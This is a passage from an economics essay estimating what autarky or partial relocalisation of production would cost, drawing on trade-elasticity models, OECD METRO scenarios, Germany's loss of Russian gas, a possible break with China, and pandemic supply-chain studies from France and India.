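Even the import share depends on how it is measured. American imports were 7.6 percent of total spending in 2014 but 14 percent of GDP, because total spending also includes what firms buy from each other. Neither figure gives the share of consumers' money that ends up with foreign producers. A car assembled in the United States may have a German transmission, for example. When Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare counted foreign work inside American products, the import share rose from about 8 to 11.4 percent. Accounting for American parts that go abroad and come back inside finished goods raised it to 12.1 percent. With e = 5, this higher share would raise the loss from 1.7 to about 2.5 percent.

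The elasticity matters more and is harder to measure. Economists usually estimate it by comparing trade between pairs of countries with different tariffs or freight costs. The median result in one large review was 5, but an influential earlier study gave a range from 2 to 12. For the United States, 2 implies a loss of 4.1 percent and 12 implies 0.7 percent. (The paper's text attaches these two losses to the wrong elasticities.)

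An elasticity of 5 may be too high for this purpose. Most of the evidence concerns buyers who switch from one foreign supplier to another, such as from Vietnam to Bangladesh. Autarky would force them to switch to home suppliers, which one of the few studies to separate the two found they do less readily. Rich countries also find it harder to replace goods from poor countries, whose products differ more from their own. In a model that allows for this difficulty, the American loss is 1.3 percent in 1995 and 2.3 percent in 2011, when the country was buying far more from China. With a single elasticity for all countries, the loss grows only from 1.1 to 1.5 percent.

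### Goods that are hard to replace

A single average elasticity also hides differences between industries. Ossa (2015), in *Why trade matters after all*, argues that imports matter little in the average industry but that a few industries cannot function properly without them, so a complete shutdown of trade is very costly.

Averaging the elasticity e across industries can understate the loss. Suppose imports are 8 percent of spending in every industry, and e is 8 in industries that account for nine-tenths of all spending and 0.5 in the rest. The average elasticity is 7.25, which gives a loss of 1.1 percent in the formula. Calculating the loss industry by industry gives 2.6 percent, and almost two-thirds of that comes from the low-elasticity industries, where imports are hard to replace.

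Losing imported inputs raises the cost further. If foreign steel becomes unavailable, machines cost more, and so does everything that factories make with them. If inputs make up half the cost of every product, a 1 percent cost increase everywhere adds another 0.5 percent in the next round and 0.25 percent in the one after, eventually reaching a total of 2 percent.

The effect on published estimates is large. The American figures below come from earlier work that Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare summarise. The cross-country averages come from Kharel's *Dissecting Gains from Trade* (2018), which covers 34 countries and regions.

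| Model | Loss for the United States, 2008 | Average loss across countries, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| One industry | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Many industries | 4.4% | 14.3% |
| Many industries with traded inputs | 8.3% | 25.5% |

Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare estimate that ending all trade would cost the United States the equivalent of 2 to 8 percent of GDP. This measures the loss of welfare, not how far GDP itself would fall. They consider the gains from trade substantial because they are about ten times the estimated benefit of eliminating booms and recessions. Even 2 percent a year would be a heavy insurance premium. It is more than twenty times the share of a year's GDP that Britain lost to the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

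Most countries would lose more than the United States, which is so large that much of its trade is internal. Belgium buys more than 30 percent of what it uses from abroad, and even the one-industry formula puts its loss at 7.7 percent. In Kharel's most detailed models, which also allow for firms entering and leaving markets, the average loss across countries is 31 to 38 percent.

The higher figures depend on an assumption in the models with many industries that people spend a fixed share of their income on each industry's products, however expensive those become. If a country cannot make one of these products at all, its calculated loss is total. This is sometimes unrealistic, since people who couldn't get bananas would eat something else. The assumption is more reasonable for fuel or fertiliser, and there the averages may even be too low, because Kharel had to leave out refined fuels for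 technical reasons. The US figure of 8.3 percent is probably a better guide for a large, diverse economy than the 38 percent figure is for an average country.

The average loss from autarky also rose as trade grew, by about 45 percent between 1995 and 2006 in the models with many industries. This was mainly because countries bought more from abroad within each industry. In the most detailed model, however, the loss fell slightly in five countries, including Britain, Canada and Belgium. OECD figures show no general decline in the use of foreign inputs since then, so the average loss has probably not fallen much.

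### Why a sudden stop costs more than a planned one

These estimates describe a country that has finished adjusting by building factories, training workers and finding new recipes. A country that loses its trade overnight has done none of this, so its buyers can switch much less and its e is lower.

Imports respond less to a tariff at first than they do after several years. *Dynamic Models, New Gains from Trade?* (Boehm, Levchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses estimates of how much imports fall when a tariff makes them 1 percent more expensive. They fall by less than 1 percent at first, by about 1.25 percent after five years, and by about 2 percent in the long run, which takes seven to ten years.

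In their model, the first years of autarky are also worse than the later ones. Firms in an open economy have spent money finding foreign customers and setting up sales abroad, and that investment becomes worthless the day trade ends. Meanwhile, the country has too few firms making the things it used to import, and it must invest in new ones while its income is falling. Consumption therefore drops below its eventual autarky level and takes several years to climb back to it.

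The transition after a country stops trading adds only modestly to the estimated loss when averaged over the whole future. In a model of 29 large economies, including it raises the value of staying open by about 9 percent on average, compared with a calculation that considers only the situation before the change and long after it. But this long-run average is little help in estimating the losses from a three-month failure, which depend on what happens in the first three months.

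The formula can give a rough estimate of the early loss. In the standard models, e is the response to a tariff minus 1, because a tariff takes part of the buyer's payment away from the seller and a higher shipping cost does not. The five-year response of 1.25 therefore gives an e of 0.25. With D = 0.92, the loss is 28 percent of income for as long as the stoppage lasts, or about 7 percent of a year's income if it lasts three months. This is an illustration and not a forecast. The formula cannot be used for the first months, when the measured response is below 1 and e is negative. A country that grows its own wheat and pumps its own oil would still have goods of value after imports stopped, but a response that low would imply that it had none. The loss in those months depends on which goods are missing and how much of them is in storage.

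The insurance case for autarky depends on this gap between short-run and long-run losses. A country that chooses autarky can phase it in over ten years, so its premium reflects the long-run elasticity, while a country that trades and is then cut off suffers the short-run loss. If the two losses were equal, autarky would be useless as insurance, because the country would suffer every year the loss it feared in only a few.

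Boehm and colleagues argue that the long-run loss is much larger than older models imply as well. After a tariff rise, some foreign firms leave the market because they earn less, and trade falls further than buyers' own willingness to switch would explain. An economist who reads e straight from the tariff evidence will therefore think that foreign goods are easier to replace than they are. The older method subtracts 1 from the long-run response of 2, leaving an e of 1. The new one subtracts a further 0.6, which is 2 ÷ 1.25 − 1 and measures how much of the response comes from firms entering and leaving. That leaves an e of 0.4. With the United States' domestic share of about 0.91, the loss rises from 9.5 to 22 percent of today's income. (The paper gives both as gains over autarky, of 10.5 and 28.3 percent. They look bigger because autarky income is the smaller base.)

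If 22 percent is right, autarky would be extremely expensive even for the country best placed to attempt it. But with a long-run tariff response of 5, the figure many textbooks use, the same correction raises the loss only from about 2.3 to 2.7 percent. Most of the difference between 2 and 22 percent therefore depends on whether trade responds to tariffs as weakly as the recent estimates indicate. Economists have not settled this, so a careful government would treat 22 percent as a serious possibility rather than the central estimate.

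### Countries that stopped trading, and one that started

Countries have rarely stopped trading altogether. In December 1807 President Thomas Jefferson's government closed American ports to foreign trade, hoping to make Britain and France respect neutral ships. The embargo lasted until March 1809. The economic historian Douglas Irwin estimated that it cost about 5 percent of 1807 national income. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare describe his result as the only direct evidence of what the United States would lose without trade.

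Esposito (2020), in *Estimating the welfare costs of autarky*, used the formula to estimate the loss from the embargo, with an elasticity estimated from American trade between 1792 and 1807. Prices and purchases influence each other, which makes it hard to tell how buyers respond to a price. Esposito therefore used changes in import tariffs, reasoning that a tariff changes the price of imports without changing what people want. Combined with the domestic share, the elasticity gave a loss of between 2.83 and 8.14 percent of real income.

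Irwin's 5 percent falls inside that range, which weakly supports the formula. The support is weak because the top of the range is nearly three times the bottom, so many different results would have fit, and because data from before the embargo can't show what happened to demand once imports had nearly stopped.

Japan did the opposite when it opened to foreign trade in the years after 1858, following more than two centuries of near-seclusion. Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimated what it gained, and Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare note that the gain was similar in size to the loss Irwin estimated for the embargo. The embargo was sudden and lasted 15 months, so its cost should be close to a short-run loss, whereas Japan had years to adjust. The similar estimates may mean that short-run and long-run losses differed little in economies of that time.

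The loss might well be different today. Most Americans in 1807 lived on farms, heated their homes with wood and used few things with foreign parts, so they could put off buying English cloth. A modern farm cannot easily put off buying fuel or a circuit board for its tractor, and the lack of one small part can now stop a great deal of production. On the other hand, the United States makes a far wider range of goods than it did then. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare themselves doubt that the embargo reveals much about the gains from trade now.

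The blockade of the Gaza Strip that began in 2007 is a modern case involving a small territory that relied heavily on outside supplies. But Gaza also went through war, political division and changes in foreign aid in the same years, and its people could not plan for a closed economy or choose which goods to keep importing. Gaza's hardship is therefore not a direct measure of what a country at peace would lose by ending trade.

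### What the formula leaves out

Many economists feel that the gains from trade must be larger than the usual estimates, often because those estimates leave out innovation. Foreign ideas arrive with foreign goods, and firms that sell to the whole world have more reason to invent something. A country that closed its borders might fall further behind each year, and after 30 years the loss could be much greater than any figure in the tables. But the evidence is weak. One study found that European firms innovated more when they faced Chinese competition, and another found that American firms innovated less. Leaving out innovation probably makes the estimated loss from autarky too low, but nobody can say by how much.

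The effect on investment is clearer. Countries import much of their machinery, so autarky would make factories more expensive to build, and the country would have fewer of them. In one model of a worldwide fall in trade costs, the benefits were 23 percent larger when investment could respond. The losses from autarky would presumably grow by a similar proportion.

Losing foreign competition seems to matter less. Home firms could raise their prices, but when economists added this effect to a model of the American economy, the estimated loss barely changed. That finding depends on strong assumptions about demand. Other flaws in an economy can make the loss smaller than the formula implies. For example, a country gains less from trade if trade moves workers into farming, where wages are lower than elsewhere. One estimate of the American loss that allows for wage gaps between industries is slightly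 lower than the standard one.

The formula also treats the country as one average household. A study of 1,444 groups of American workers, sorted by education and local area, found that the great majority would be poorer without trade, but 26 groups lose from it, one of them by 3.2 percent. The country as a whole gains 1.5 percent. Poorer groups gain less because they face more competition from imports, and giving their gains and losses extra weight reduces the overall gain to 1.4 percent. In this study, then, accounting for distribution slightly reduces the estimated loss from autarky, and giving the poor still more weight would reduce it further.

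Countries with few natural resources would lose more. The standard models don't treat oil, gas or minerals separately, but a country without oil can't produce it at any price. Including such resources makes the estimated loss much larger for countries that lack a good mix of them. The estimate for the United States hardly changes because it has plenty.

The formula also compares only normal years, so it leaves out the benefit of importing food after a bad harvest at home. Losing that benefit adds to the cost of autarky.

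For a complete stop, the most important omission is the greater value of the last few imports. Nobody has observed a modern economy with imports close to zero, so every estimate extrapolates from how buyers behave in ordinary conditions. With a constant e, giving up the last 1 percent of spending on imports costs about as much as giving up the first. But a country would give up foreign biscuits long before foreign insulin, so demand for the remaining imports would become steadily less flexible. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare accept that this could make the true gains from trade much larger than their range. A country that brought most production home but kept importing the few things it could not make might avoid a large part of the cost of autarky, though it would remain exposed to a failure in their supply.

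## What would it cost to bring only part of production home?

Most governments that worry about foreign supply want only to bring a few industries home or buy somewhat less abroad. The cost depends on which imports they replace and how. The possibilities range from one country losing one supplier of one product, as Germany did when Russian gas stopped in 2022, to every country turning away from foreign suppliers of everything, a scenario that exists only in models.

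### A world with 25 percent tariffs

The OECD estimates in its *Supply Chain Resilience Review* (2025) that relocalisation would reduce world trade by more than 18 percent and world GDP by more than 5 percent. These figures come from the OECD's trade model, METRO, and first appeared in the 2020 working paper *Efficiency and risks in global value chains in the context of COVID-19*.

METRO is a large set of equations describing industries, households and governments in 22 countries and regions. A computer finds the prices at which supply matches demand everywhere. The OECD's economists solved it once for an "interconnected" world much like the present one, and again for a "localised" world with three changes:

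- Every region raises its import tariffs to 25 percent on all products. Rich countries last had tariffs around that level just after the Second World War.
- Each country spends 1 percent of GDP on subsidies for workers and capital in its own industries, leaving out services.
- Firms find it harder to switch from one source of inputs to another.

In the OECD's *Global value chains*, a policy brief on the same model run, Italy loses least and Canada most among the OECD members modelled separately.

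| Country | Change in GDP | Change in imports |
|---|---|---|
| India | −1.1% | −11.4% |
| Italy | −3.2% | −9.6% |
| Japan | −3.9% | −20.4% |
| Germany | −5.1% | −11.4% |
| United States | −6.9% | −20.0% |
| Korea | −7.4% | −24.1% |
| United Kingdom | −12.2% | −24.4% |
| Canada | −13.1% | −25.0% |
| World | −5.5% | −18.1% |

These are surprisingly large losses for a partial retreat. The United States keeps four-fifths of its imports and still loses 6.9 percent of GDP, while the usual estimates of what it would lose without any trade at all run from 2 to 8 percent. (Those estimates measure welfare, so the comparison is rough.)

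A textbook rule of thumb gives a much lower figure. With a 25 percent tariff, buyers switch from an import to a home product only if the home product costs less than 25 percent more than the import did before the tariff. The extra cost ranges from almost nothing to almost 25 percent, so the average loss is about 12.5 percent of the value of the imports given up. World trade is about 31 percent of world GDP. If it fell by 18 percent, trade worth 5.6 percent of GDP would disappear, and the loss would be 12.5 percent of that, or 0.7 percent of GDP.

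The OECD's estimated loss is nearly eight times what the rule gives. The rule's figure is probably too low, because it assumes that displaced workers and machines soon find other uses. But much of the difference must come from the other two changes in the model, the subsidies and the harder switching, and the brief gives only the combined effect of all three. The 5 percent is therefore best read as the loss from a clumsy retreat by all countries at once. A country that chose its industries carefully should lose much less.

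### Does turning inward make an economy steadier?

A high premium might be acceptable if it provided a lot of protection. To test this, the OECD economists raised the cost of one region's trade with all others by 10 percent, recorded how much GDP changed in each country, and repeated this for each region in turn. OECD economist Van Tongeren notes that a 10 percent fall in trade costs has an equal and opposite effect, so the test also covers good surprises.

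GDP moved by an average of 0.63 percent in the interconnected world and 1.03 percent in the localised world. The average swing in consumption also grew, from 1.77 to 2.70 percent. GDP became less stable in 16 of the 22 countries and regions, and the worst affected were exporters of raw materials such as Russia, Argentina and Brazil.

This is because trade spreads out shocks. If transport to and from France becomes more expensive, a German carmaker that buys French parts can switch to a Czech supplier, so the disruption has a fairly small effect on everyone else. In the localised world, the German firm has fewer foreign suppliers and can't switch between them as easily, so more of the adjustment falls on prices and production at home. A country also has fewer ways to use trade to soften shocks that start at home, which already cause about half of the variation in GDP in the interconnected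 world.

Six economies did become steadier: France, Korea, Mexico, Turkey, the United States and the group of South-East Asian countries. They rely heavily on foreign inputs, so they had the most exposure to reduce. Korea's swings shrank the most, by three-quarters of a percentage point, but it gave up 7.4 percent of GDP. Swings in the other five typically shrank by about a fifth of a point. For the United States, that means giving up 6.9 percent of GDP every year to save roughly 0.2 percent in a year with a shock, which would not be worthwhile even if a shock came every year.

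Defenders of relocalisation have good answers to some of this, the strongest being that the model assumes part of its conclusion. It assumes that firms in the localised world switch suppliers less easily, on the reasoning that subsidies might come with conditions about buying at home. But a government could pay for a domestic vitamin plant and leave millers free to buy wherever they like, which would give the country one more supplier than before.

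The shocks are also mild, a 10 percent rise in trade costs in one region at a time, whereas the failures that matter here would stop deliveries altogether, perhaps in every country on the same day. The test averages over all the shocks, but people buy insurance for the worst case. In a later study with METRO, *Shocks in a highly interlinked global economy*, Arriola, Kowalski and van Tongeren (2024) cut the output of one industry in one country at a time. Most disruptions that travelled along international supply chains had effects about a hundredth the size of the original shock, but a small share had effects more than three times as large. Several shocks together could seriously harm a single industry.

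These answers weaken the OECD's claim that localised economies are less stable, but they don't show that such economies are more stable. Even with 25 percent tariffs, most countries in the model still import at least three-quarters of what they did before, so a complete stop in imports would hurt them nearly as badly as it would without the tariffs. *Decoupling Global Value Chains* (Eppinger, Krebs and colleagues, 2021), which uses a separate trade model, also supports the finding that a general retreat is expensive. It found that shutting down international supply chains caused substantial welfare losses in every country.

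### Germany without Russian gas

Losing one supplier is different from losing them all. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought 55 percent of its gas from Russia, and that gas met about 15 percent of its total energy needs. The head of the chemicals company BASF warned that ending Russian gas imports could destroy the whole German economy.

Less than two weeks after the invasion, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated the damage in *What if?*. They assumed that other sellers could replace very little of the gas in the first year, leaving a gap of half of normal consumption. Power stations could save 20 percent of normal consumption by burning coal instead, so households, factories and offices would have to absorb a shortfall of about 30 percent of Germany's gas, or 8 percent of its energy.

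Their most detailed model put the loss at only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of national spending, or €80 to €120 per person over a year. A simpler, more pessimistic model put it at 2.2 percent of GDP, or up to €1,000 per person. Their forecast was a fall in GDP of 0.5 to 3 percent, assuming the government and the central bank would prevent a wider slump.

The gap between this forecast and BASF's comes down to how easily gas users can switch to something else. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, s, which works like the trade elasticity but applies to inputs in production. If gas normally accounts for a share a of costs and its supply falls to a fraction g of normal, a standard model gives

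*output as a fraction of normal = [a × g^(1 − 1/s) + (1 − a)]^(1/(1 − 1/s))*

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) uses a model of this kind to show that a 20 percent cut in gas reduces output by 20 percent if s is zero, but by only 2.7 percent if s is 0.05. Setting a at 1 percent reproduces this result, and the same formula gives the loss for cuts of other sizes.

| Cut in gas supply | Output lost, s = 0 | Output lost, s = 0.05 | Output lost, s = 0.1 |
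|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 36.3% | 18.2% |

Even a slight ability to switch keeps losses from the first cuts very small, because people stop heating empty rooms before they shut down a glass furnace. But once half the gas is gone, even the more flexible economy in the last column loses nearly a fifth of its output. The table also explains why economists and engineers argued so bitterly in 2022. An engineer looking at one furnace sees the case in the s = 0 column, and may be right about that furnace.

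Russia cut gas deliveries sharply in June 2022 and shut off its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Moll and his co-authors, two of whom had worked on the original forecast, found that Germany used about 20 percent less gas from July 2022 to March 2023 than in earlier years, with industry down 26 percent and households down 17 percent. GDP fell by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass dropped by up to 20 percent, but the losses did not spread through the rest of manufacturing, partly because firms could import gas-intensive products.

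Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same events. Economists had expected strong growth in 2022, so flat GDP meant a loss. One year after the invasion, output was 4.3 percent below pre-invasion forecasts, and real wages were 3.4 percent below. Neither side was neutral, since both had earlier forecasts to defend. Krebs's had a worst case of 12 percent.

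The 4.3 percent figure overstates the effect of the gas stop because it includes the war's other effects, such as general uncertainty and rising interest rates. But the GDP figures that Moll and colleagues rely on measure only output, so they leave out the higher cost of imported energy. Germany's bill for these imports rose from €70 billion to €137 billion in 2022, an increase of about 2 percent of national income, even though the country used less energy. A loss of 2 to 4 percent of income for a year seems a fair estimate for the whole energy crisis, and the stop in Russian deliveries accounts for only part of it.

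Critics also point out that Germany could still fill its storage with Russian gas from April to August. Moll and colleagues calculate that it could have managed without that gas. Storage was about 65 percent full at the end of the winter and would still have been about 25 percent full if deliveries had stopped in March.

For insuring against AI failures, the most useful comment is Hassan's (2023) point in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that such forecasts assume prices and incentives keep working. German factories saved gas because it became expensive, and foreign sellers sent tankers for the same reason. If a failure disabled the systems that carry prices, orders and payments, firms would not know what to save or whom to buy from, and the loss would move closer to that in the s = 0 column. Germany also replaced much of its gas through trade, including American liquefied gas imported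 through Dutch terminals. A more self-sufficient Germany with fewer foreign contacts might have found this harder.

### A German break with China

China supplies Germany with thousands of products, so a break with China would be broader than the loss of Russian gas but narrower than the OECD's general retreat. The OECD Review found that countries now buy 50 percent more products from a narrow range of suppliers than in the late 1990s. Countries outside the OECD account for almost all of that rise. China's contribution to such concentration grew from 5 to 30 percent over 25 years.

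*What if?* (Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Kiel Institute, models a world split into a Western bloc, a Chinese bloc and a group of neutral countries. In the model, Germany stops trading with the Chinese bloc and redirects that trade to the other two. An abrupt break costs Germany about 5 percent of national spending at first, comparable to the financial crisis or the pandemic, and about 1.5 percent a year in the long run. A gradual withdrawal avoids most of the initial loss.

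According to the German science news service idw (2023), the researchers chose cautious elasticities to get an upper bound, although the model doesn't capture every way a slump can make itself worse. GPPi's *Calculating the Costs of Decoupling* (2023), a commentary from a Berlin think tank, welcomes the attempt but calls the scenarios unrealistic. That is a fair objection to using the 5 percent as a forecast, but the figure is still informative as an estimate of what it costs to cut off one very large supplier. The long-run figure is less than a third of the 5.1 percent that Germany loses in the OECD's localised scenario.

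Withdrawing from China now, while Germany can do so slowly, would cost 1.5 percent of spending every year, whether or not a break came later. If a break did come, the early withdrawal would save only the extra cost of being unprepared, which is 3.5 percent in the first year. If that extra cost faded steadily to nothing over four years, it would total almost 9 percent of a year's spending. On these numbers, a complete withdrawal is worthwhile only if the chance of a break is above about one in six every year. Replacing just the few Chinese products that would be hardest to find elsewhere could prevent much of the same loss at far lower cost.

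### Chips, medicines and minerals

The premium for a single product is much easier to work out than the premium for a whole economy:

*premium = share of income spent on the product × part of it moved home × extra cost of making it there.*

If a country spends 1 percent of its income on computer chips, moves half of that production home and pays 20 percent more for that half, the extra cost is 0.1 percent of income. Even a product that costs twice as much to make at home adds very little if people spend hardly anything on it, as with the vitamins in flour.

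Chips have the best-documented cost gap. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, including up to $6.6 billion for the Arizona plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost 5 to 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. That gap is presumably on top of the subsidy. TSMC announced the first plant in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, so the protection took more than four years to arrive. It is also incomplete, because the plant depends on Dutch machines and in 2025 some of its most advanced chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

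The price gap can be wider for minerals. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave the mining company MP Materials a ten-year guarantee of at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main ingredient of strong magnets. This was nearly twice the Chinese market price at the time. The deal also included a new magnet factory, due to start up in 2028. Until such a plant opens, a country would need a reserve of the metal or another seller.

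For medicines, the cheapest step may be to keep an existing factory. In 2020 the Austrian government agreed to put about €50 million into modernising the Sandoz penicillin works at Kundl, as part of an investment of more than €150 million. Spread over ten years, that grant costs roughly 50 cents a year for each Austrian. Rebuilding a closed antibiotics industry would cost far more, since the workers and suppliers would be gone too.

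These prices are small compared with the OECD's 5 percent, but they cover single products and usually only one or two stages of production. Face masks, Van Tongeren's example, are simple to sew, but they need a special polypropylene fabric and machines that weld it with ultrasound. A country that wanted the entire chain, with enough capacity for a pandemic, would have to support all of it through years of low demand. If it did the same for many essential goods, the combined premium would be large.

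### Why later steps cost more, and who pays

Costs rise faster than the amount of production that comes home. As a rule of thumb, when a government doubles a tariff, buyers give up about twice as many imports and lose about twice as much, on average, on each one, so the total loss is about four times as large. A 5 percent tariff would cost roughly one twenty-fifth as much as a 25 percent tariff. The rule breaks down for the last few imports, because no tariff will produce a domestic substitute for something a country cannot make.

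The loss to the country can also be much smaller than the extra amount shoppers pay. Suppose people buy 100 jars of a product at £1 each, 40 of them imported. A 25 percent tariff raises the price of every jar to £1.25, including those made at home, because home producers no longer face competition at £1. If people still buy 100 jars and home production rises to 80, imports fall to 20 and shoppers pay £25 more. The government collects £5 of that in tariffs. Home producers get the other £20, but spend about £2.50 of it on the higher cost of making the extra 20 jars. The country loses only this £2.50, and the rest moves from shoppers to the government and the producers' owners and workers.

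An economist would put the premium at £2.50, but a family on a low income would reasonably put it at £25. If the product is food or fuel, that family also spends a larger share of its income on it than a rich family does. Similarly, during Germany's energy crisis, GDP was almost flat while real wages had their largest fall since 1950. Bachmann and colleagues recommended paying poor households directly instead of capping gas prices, so that everyone would still have a reason to use less gas.

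A subsidy puts the cost on taxpayers rather than shoppers. If the government paid producers 25p for each of the 20 extra jars, it would spend £5 and the shop price would stay at £1. But the government might not be able to tell the extra jars from the 60 that producers would have made anyway, and paying for all 80 would cost £20.

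## Did local production hold up better in the pandemic?

Paying extra for home production makes sense only if it keeps running when foreign supply stops. The pandemic tested this when governments closed workplaces across most of the world within about two months in early 2020. On average, home supply did no better than foreign supply. Relying more on home supply would have helped some countries, mostly those whose own lockdowns were mild.

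### Sixty-four countries with and without trade

The fullest estimate comes from Bonadio, Huo and colleagues (2020), in *Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic*. Their model covers 64 countries, each with 33 industries that buy from one another at home and abroad. It treats a lockdown as lost labour:

*labour lost in an occupation = share of its work that people cannot do from home × severity of the country's lockdown.*

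The share of work that can be done from home ranges from 90 percent in information technology to 11 percent in hotels and restaurants, and for single occupations it runs from all of it for programmers to none for cooks. To measure how severe each lockdown was, the economists took each government's highest score by the end of April 2020 on a strictness index from 0 to 100. They then rescaled the scores so that modelled factory output fell about as much as actual output did that month. Health care loses no labour in the model because lockdowns exempted health workers.

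The economists ran the same lockdowns twice, once with the trade of 2015 and once in a world where trade costs are so high that nothing crosses a border. GDP fell by an average of 29.6 percent with trade and 30.2 percent without it. (Both figures describe the depth of the lockdowns and not a whole year. They are also changes in logarithms, which exaggerate large falls, so 29.6 is really about 26 percent.)

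With trade, lockdowns abroad caused about 23 percent of the average fall in output. Isolation would not have prevented that loss, because firms unable to buy foreign inputs would have had to buy more at home, where there was also a lockdown. Results for individual countries show both effects.

| Country | Fall due to own lockdown, with trade | Fall due to lockdowns abroad | Total fall with trade | Fall in isolation |
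|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5.7 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 7.2 |
| Japan | 7.9 | 3.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| United States | 12.0 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 13.7 |
| Germany | 12.2 | 5.4 | 17.6 | 15.0 |
| China | 26.6 | 2.7 | 29.3 | 29.9 |
| Peru | 48.6 | 6.2 | 54.8 | 63.6 |
| India | 62.8 | 4.2 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

Isolation reduces Sweden's damage from abroad by 5.6 points and increases the damage from its own lockdown by 1.5, so Sweden comes out ahead. India comes out behind, because isolation reduces its damage from abroad by 4.2 points but increases the damage from its own lockdown by 11.4. The two countries differ mostly because India's lockdown was stricter, scoring 100 on the strictness index compared with Sweden's 46. Most of India's workplaces were shut, so its foreign suppliers were more likely to be open than its own firms. The reverse was true for Sweden.

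34 countries do better with trade and 29 do better in isolation, while Indonesia does equally well either way. Sweden gains the most from isolation (4.1 percentage points) and Peru loses the most (8.8). This makes isolation poor insurance, because the countries it helps are mainly those with small losses anyway, and it makes the worst losses worse. The comparison of percentage falls also leaves out that isolated countries start out poorer, because they have already given up the gains from trade.

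Isolation looks worse still when measured by consumption, which falls by an average of 30.1 percent without trade and 27.6 percent with it. A country under a strict lockdown produces less, so its exports become scarce and their prices rise relative to import prices. This partly offsets the fall in consumption when the country trades, but not when it is isolated.

Relocalising one industry's supply chain at a time made almost no difference. National GDP rarely changed by more than 1.2 points, even in the extreme cases. The industry itself seldom gained much, and health, which gained the most, still gained very little. This result counts against targeted relocalisation only where the new domestic suppliers would also have to close in a lockdown, so it would not apply to a mask factory that the government exempted.

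### How far to trust the model

The model's falls in factory output have a correlation of 0.56 with the real ones across 39 countries, which is respectable for a model with a single cause. I would worry more about how foreign shortages reduce GDP in the model. A shortage of foreign inputs makes work less productive, so pay falls and people choose to work less, and GDP falls because of the lost hours. If people in the model hardly change their hours in response to pay, the foreign share of the loss drops from 23 percent to 0.3 percent.

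 A real assembly line stops when a part is missing, whatever its workers would accept in pay.

The model also lets firms switch between inputs fairly easily, with an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the 0.05 in the German gas example. *Disruption of international trade and its propagation through firm-level domestic supply chains*, a study of Japan, raises another objection: models built from whole countries and industries ignore the links between individual firms, which can spread a shock further. These objections suggest that the model understates the harm from missing inputs. But home inputs go missing too, so correcting for this would not clearly favour isolation.

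### French firms that lost their Chinese suppliers

China closed its factories in late January 2020, about six weeks before lockdowns began in France's other main trading partners. Local sourcing should have had its greatest advantage during those weeks, because Chinese supply had failed while French supply continued.

Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean (2022), in *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains*, followed about 30,000 French firms that both import inputs and export. They measured how the gap changed between firms that had bought from China in the five months before the shock and firms that had imported only from elsewhere. According to their summary for France's statistics office, *The effects of the shortage of Chinese inputs on French firms* (2024), the exposed firms' imports fell by 23.1 percent between February and June, 7.4 points more than the other firms' imports. Relative to the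 comparison group, the exposed firms' domestic sales fell by 5.5 percent and their exports by 5 percent. The gap peaked in April, at 12 percent for domestic sales and 15 percent for exports, and had closed by June.

Exposed firms rationed their exports. In April they exported about a tenth fewer products, and to about a tenth fewer countries, but mostly kept supplying their main markets. Firms that bought a large share of their inputs from China did not clearly suffer more than firms that bought a small share, perhaps because a single missing component can stop production, even if it is cheap.

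The economists got similar results when they used 33,645 firms with no imports as the comparison. This is close to a direct test of local sourcing, and the benefit is modest. A 5 percent loss of exports over five months is about 2 percent of a year's exports. Even if every lost sale were lost income, a firm that gave up 1 percent of its sales each year to buy at home would break even only if such an interruption came every other year. The true benefit may be somewhat larger, since the comparison firms had suppliers who also depended on China.

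Having a second source before the shock made little difference, except for standardised inputs. Many firms without one found a new supplier after the shock began. About 5 percent of the exposed firms relied on products for which China supplies at least 60 percent of world exports, and these firms' exports fell further.

Inventories worked much better. Exposed firms in the top fifth of their industry for stocks relative to sales had no drop in exports compared with similar firms that did not buy from China. The stock figures date from 2018 and combine parts with finished goods, so they cannot show how many days' supply of which parts a firm needs. The stocks also protected firms only against a short shock. By 2021, after 18 months of disruption, French manufacturers' stocks were at a historic low. Whether stocks are a better buy than home production depends on the cost of holding them.

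### Indian firms that lost their Indian suppliers

Domestic suppliers can fail as badly as foreign ones. India imposed a national lockdown on 25 March 2020 and classed each district as red, orange or green, with the tightest rules in red districts. In *Supply Chain Resilience*, Khanna, Morales and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) used tax records of shipments worth more than about $700 to, from or within one large state. They scored each firm by where its suppliers were, weighted by how much it had bought from each before the lockdown. They compared firms in the same industry and district whose customers faced similar restrictions, so the firms differed mainly in where their suppliers were.

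A firm whose exposure was one standard deviation above average cut its input purchases by up to 34 percent, and its sales to other firms fell by up to 21 percent. In normal times, about 31 percent of a firm's supplier links lapsed from one quarter to the next, and exposure raised that share by another 5 percentage points. In a smaller sample, the exposure of a firm's suppliers' suppliers led to about half as many extra lapsed links as the exposure of its direct suppliers.

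Most of the harm came from supply relationships that ended. Firms' purchases from suppliers that kept trading with them fell by only 6 percent. The losses lasted through 2020, although these lockdowns ended within about three months. Buyers may have expected more closures or found it hard to replace a supplier.

Firms that bought complex products, or products with few possible sellers, kept more of their suppliers and lost less output. Khanna and colleagues suggest that these firms had invested more in their supplier relationships beforehand. The result fits poorly with the usual advice to have many interchangeable suppliers. However, it concerns which firms kept their suppliers, and a firm whose only supplier closes permanently is still in trouble.

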